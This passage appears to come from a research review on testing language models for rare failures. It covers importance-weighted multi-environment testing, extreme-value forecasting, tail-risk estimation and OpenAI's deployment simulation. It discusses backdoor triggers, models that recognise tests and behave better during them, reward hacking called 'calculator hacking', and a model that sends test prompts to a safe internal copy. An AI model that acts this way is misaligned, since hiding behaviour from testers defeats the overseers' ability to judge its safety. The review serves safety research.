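A more basic problem is that the proof corrects for the probe's mistakes incorrectly. Suppose 5% of deployed inputs are triggers, the loss is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere, and the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input. The true risk is 0.05, but the preprint's formula converges to about −0.014 as the number of samples grows. The first bound does not depend on this formula, and its proof takes only a few lines.

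### Testing many environments at once

A tester who can sample from deployment avoids the problem of triggers that are rare only in testing. But a language model has many deployments, and each company, language or group of users has its own mix of prompts. Wu and colleagues call each such distribution an environment, and ask how many tests a tester needs to estimate the average loss in every environment at once. They write m for the number of environments, ε for the desired accuracy, and δ for the permitted probability of failure.

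If the m environments have nothing in common, the tester needs on the order of m/ε² tests to reach an accuracy of ε. In the proof, each environment consists of a single input, on which the model fails with probability either 1/2 + 2ε or 1/2 − 2ε, depending on a coin toss. Determining which probability applies takes on the order of 1/ε² runs of that input, and those runs provide no information about the other inputs. For 1,000 environments and an accuracy of 0.01, the total is roughly ten million tests. Estimating only the loss in the worst environment doesn't reduce this number, since any of them could be the worst.

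When environments overlap, one test can count towards several of them. The tester draws inputs from a common distribution q. To estimate the loss in an environment p, they multiply the loss on each input z by p(z)/q(z) and average the results. An input that is twice as common in p as in q therefore counts double. This method is called importance weighting. The expected value of the average equals the expected loss in p because q(z) cancels.

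Large weights are a problem because a few rare inputs can then dominate the average. The χ² divergence measures how serious this is:

χ²(p‖q) = (the sum of p(z)²/q(z) over all inputs z) − 1.

For any choice of q, some environment has the largest divergence. The χ²-radius V is the smallest value that this largest divergence can take when the tester chooses q as well as possible. The variance of a weighted loss is then at most 1 + V, and Wu and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor,

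(1 + V) log(m/δ) / ε²

tests are enough. Their tester splits the tests into batches and takes the median of the batch averages, so that a few heavy weights cannot spoil the estimate.

Suppose 1,000 companies use the same ten kinds of prompts in different proportions. If the tester draws all ten kinds equally often, no weight exceeds 10 and V is at most 9. With δ = 0.05, the factor (1 + V) log(m/δ) is about 99, compared with a factor of 1,000 for unrelated environments. If the environments shared no inputs, V would be 999 and weighting would save nothing.

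The same calculation applies to the model with triggers. Relative to the test distribution, a trigger has a weight of 0.05/10^−6 = 50,000, and the χ² divergence is about 2,500. Even a tester who knew these weights would need on the order of 25 million tests for an accuracy of 0.01, compared with about 10,000 if they sampled from deployment. A tester who doesn't know the triggers cannot compute the weights.

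The method can also cover infinitely many environments. Suppose each input is a string of k independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability θ, and the tester wants the average loss for every θ between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues first replace this range with about 2k/ε values of θ, spaced closely enough that moving to the nearest one changes the average loss by at most ε/2. They then bound V for these values.

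For any given θ, the number of 1s in the string usually differs from kθ by at most a few multiples of √k. About √k ranges of this width cover all possible numbers of 1s, and V is of order √k. The number of tests is therefore at most of order √k log(k/(εδ))/ε², whichever strings the model fails on. For k = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, there are two million values of θ, but V is at most about 125.

Wu and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound for testers who sample from a fixed distribution, provided that no environment puts far more weight than the tests do on extremely rare inputs. Without this condition, V can overstate the difficulty. For example, a set of inputs that makes up 0.1% of an environment but only a billionth of the tests adds about 1,000 to the χ² divergence. The set changes the average loss by at most 0.001, however, so a tester who wants an accuracy of 0.01 can ignore it.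 Whether a lower bound in terms of V holds without the condition is an open problem.

The logarithm of m, however, is unavoidable even when V is at most 1. The proof uses many environments that each cover half of a small set of inputs, and a model that fails slightly more often in one of these halves. A tester who estimates every average loss accurately can identify that half, but the tester gets only about ε² bits of information about it from each answer.

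### Extrapolating from a thousand prompts

These guarantees concern average loss. An evaluator who knows a model's failure rate to within 0.01 still cannot tell whether it will fail zero times or thousands of times over a million prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from tests in which none occurred.

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce many harmless answers and occasionally a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call the probability of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability, p. This probability is more informative than a single pass or fail, because two prompts that both pass may have probabilities of 10^−8 and 10^−4.

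The method scores each test prompt as −log(−log p), which rises with p. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher, and extends the line to rarer prompts. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, predicts such a line for many distributions.

On this line, log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The example below shows how the forecast works and how sensitive it is. Its last two rows are extrapolations.

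| Share of prompts with a higher p | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10^−8 | 10^−8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^−4 | 10^−5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0007 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.011 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average. It gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method being tested.

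They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output in deployments of up to 500,000 prompts. Forecasts made from 1,000 test prompts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated directly from the model's output probabilities. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues instead sampled answers repeatedly and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

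This approach comes with no guarantee. It assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the deployed ones and that the line continues beyond the tested range. A model with a single secret password breaks the second assumption, because the password has an elicitation probability of 1 that can't be predicted from the other prompts' scores.

### Raising the probability of rare answers

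To use such a method, an evaluator has to measure small elicitation probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests that sometimes produce harmful answers. The study gave five models 313 harmful requests without any trick to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

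Sampling ten thousand answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues apply importance weighting to answers instead of inputs. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal values, sample answers from that version, and grade them. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. In their tests, the results matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10^−4. At that probability, 500 direct samples would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

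This method takes more than black-box access, because the evaluator needs the model's internal values and the probabilities of its answers. It also requires overlap, as before, so the estimate will usually be too low if the original model can produce a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never gives. The result applies to only one wording of the request, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

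Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the answers. They estimate how often a random prompt makes a model write at least 20,000 tokens. A fixed rule turns 200 random numbers into a prompt of 40 tokens, which defines the distribution exactly. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the procedure went as follows:

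1. Run 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the longest responses, which here meant at least 878 tokens.
2. Make small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, and accept a change only if the response still has at least 878 tokens. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts again.
3. Keep the top tenth and repeat. The cutoff rose to 1,719 tokens and then to 8,118.
4. In the last group, about a third of the responses reached 20,000 tokens.

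The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one prompt in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 runs, whereas direct sampling would take about 9,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such response. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimate was 1.3%.

Eshra and colleagues warn that these rates do not describe real users. Each prompt distribution relies on the vocabulary of a language model they chose, and choosing a different model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Their method agreed well with direct sampling in the four cases they compared, and they claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those cases cover.

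The method also can work only if severity increases in steps, because it finds very long responses by first finding fairly long ones. A circuit that fails on one short interval outputs 0 everywhere else, so step 1 has nothing to rank.

### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI try to make the test distribution match deployment. They take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and let the new model write the next response. A separate model then grades the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates of misbehaviour.

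They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, cover only forbidden content such as sexual material. For that kind of misbehaviour, the simulation was right in 92% of cases and the older tests in 54%. Across 60 combinations of release and misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This figure probably makes the forecasts look better than they are, because a high correlation is easier to achieve when some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others.

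The forecast that nothing will change is a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat it in 11 of 20 categories, and Williams and colleagues' preregistered test showed no overall advantage. Eleven categories changed substantially, and the simulation beat the forecast in eight of those. Williams and colleagues fixed the predictions before looking at the real rates, but they had updated the method after the model's release.

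The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", a way of earning reward in training without doing the intended work. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations and found that most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfectly simulated environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

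The detection threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, or one response in 33,000. A behaviour a third as common would go undetected but still occur about 10,000 times in a billion responses. The data also exclude business customers, programmers using the API, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply to only part of the model's use.

Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats. The resulting forecasts were weaker but still informative.

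### Models that recognize tests

A model may detect from a prompt's style that it is being tested, and behave better than usual. In Srivastava's terms, a trigger is then any input that does not look like a test. Suppose a model recognizes 99% of test prompts and mistakes 2% of real prompts for tests. Triggers then make up 1% of test prompts (ε = 0.01) and 98% of real ones (δ = 0.98). A random sample of 300 tests would still have about a 95% chance of including one that the model does not recognize, so large test sets will miss the misbehaviour only if the model recognizes tests almost perfectly. But the measured failure rate would be about a hundredth of the real one.

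Williams and colleagues measured how often models showed signs of recognizing a test. The rate was far higher in traditional evaluations than in real conversations, but the rate in replayed conversations was close to that in real ones. This is good evidence that replaying conversations brings ε close to δ for this kind of trigger, at least in ordinary chats.

The evidence is weaker for a model that gives no sign of what it has recognized. The average rates could also match even if a rare clue reveals the simulation. Tools are the most likely source of such clues, because they depend on files and websites that a simulation has to imitate. The errors in the forecasts show that the simulated environment differs from the real one, though nobody has shown that a model used those differences to recognize a test.

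### Are black-box evaluations enough for safety decisions?

Developers use evaluations to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add. Srivastava argues that black-box tests alone cannot support worst-case guarantees, and that developers also need safeguards in training, limits built into the system, white-box methods and monitoring after release.

The best argument on this side is that a clean test result cannot settle the most important disagreement. Suppose a model detects every test prompt and sends it to an internal copy of a safe model, but answers all other prompts itself. Its test answers are identical to the safe model's, so by Bayes' rule they don't change the odds between the two. A clean result therefore shouldn't reassure people who think training could produce such a model, while people who find the idea absurd had little reason to worry before the test. The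 two groups will keep interpreting the same results differently until they have other evidence about whether training could produce such a model.

Defenders of black-box evaluation can reply that a release decision seldom needs a proof covering every input, and that no one can currently provide one. Developers need to know roughly how often each kind of harm will occur, and they can check such forecasts after release, as Williams and colleagues did. A record of successful forecasts is evidence about models that training has actually produced, whereas Srivastava's bounds concern worst-case models. Srivastava notes in the preprint that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have such triggers.

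Each argument is convincing for a different kind of decision. A simulation with real conversations is good evidence about whether a new model will produce more sexual content than the last one, and its errors are measurable. But if a decision depends on a model never helping anyone build a biological weapon, a detection threshold of one in 33,000 is far too high, and successful forecasts about common misbehaviour are little evidence about that kind of failure. Those forecasts were also about models that, as far as anyone knows, were not hiding their behaviour from testers.

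A harmful answer in a test is also more conclusive than a test without one, because it proves that the model can give that answer, whatever one assumes about the untested prompts. It can therefore justify delaying a release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes its simulation as a complement to targeted evaluations and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

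Monitoring after release can catch failures that testing before release misses. In the first example, 100,000 tests before release would probably have included no triggers. If one deployed input in twenty is a trigger, however, 59 randomly chosen deployed conversations include at least one with 95% probability. An operator could release a model to a small group first and grade a sample of its conversations. As in the defence game, the operator then judges only inputs that arrive. This works for harms that the operator can recognize and reverse, but it comes too late if the first failure is a disaster.
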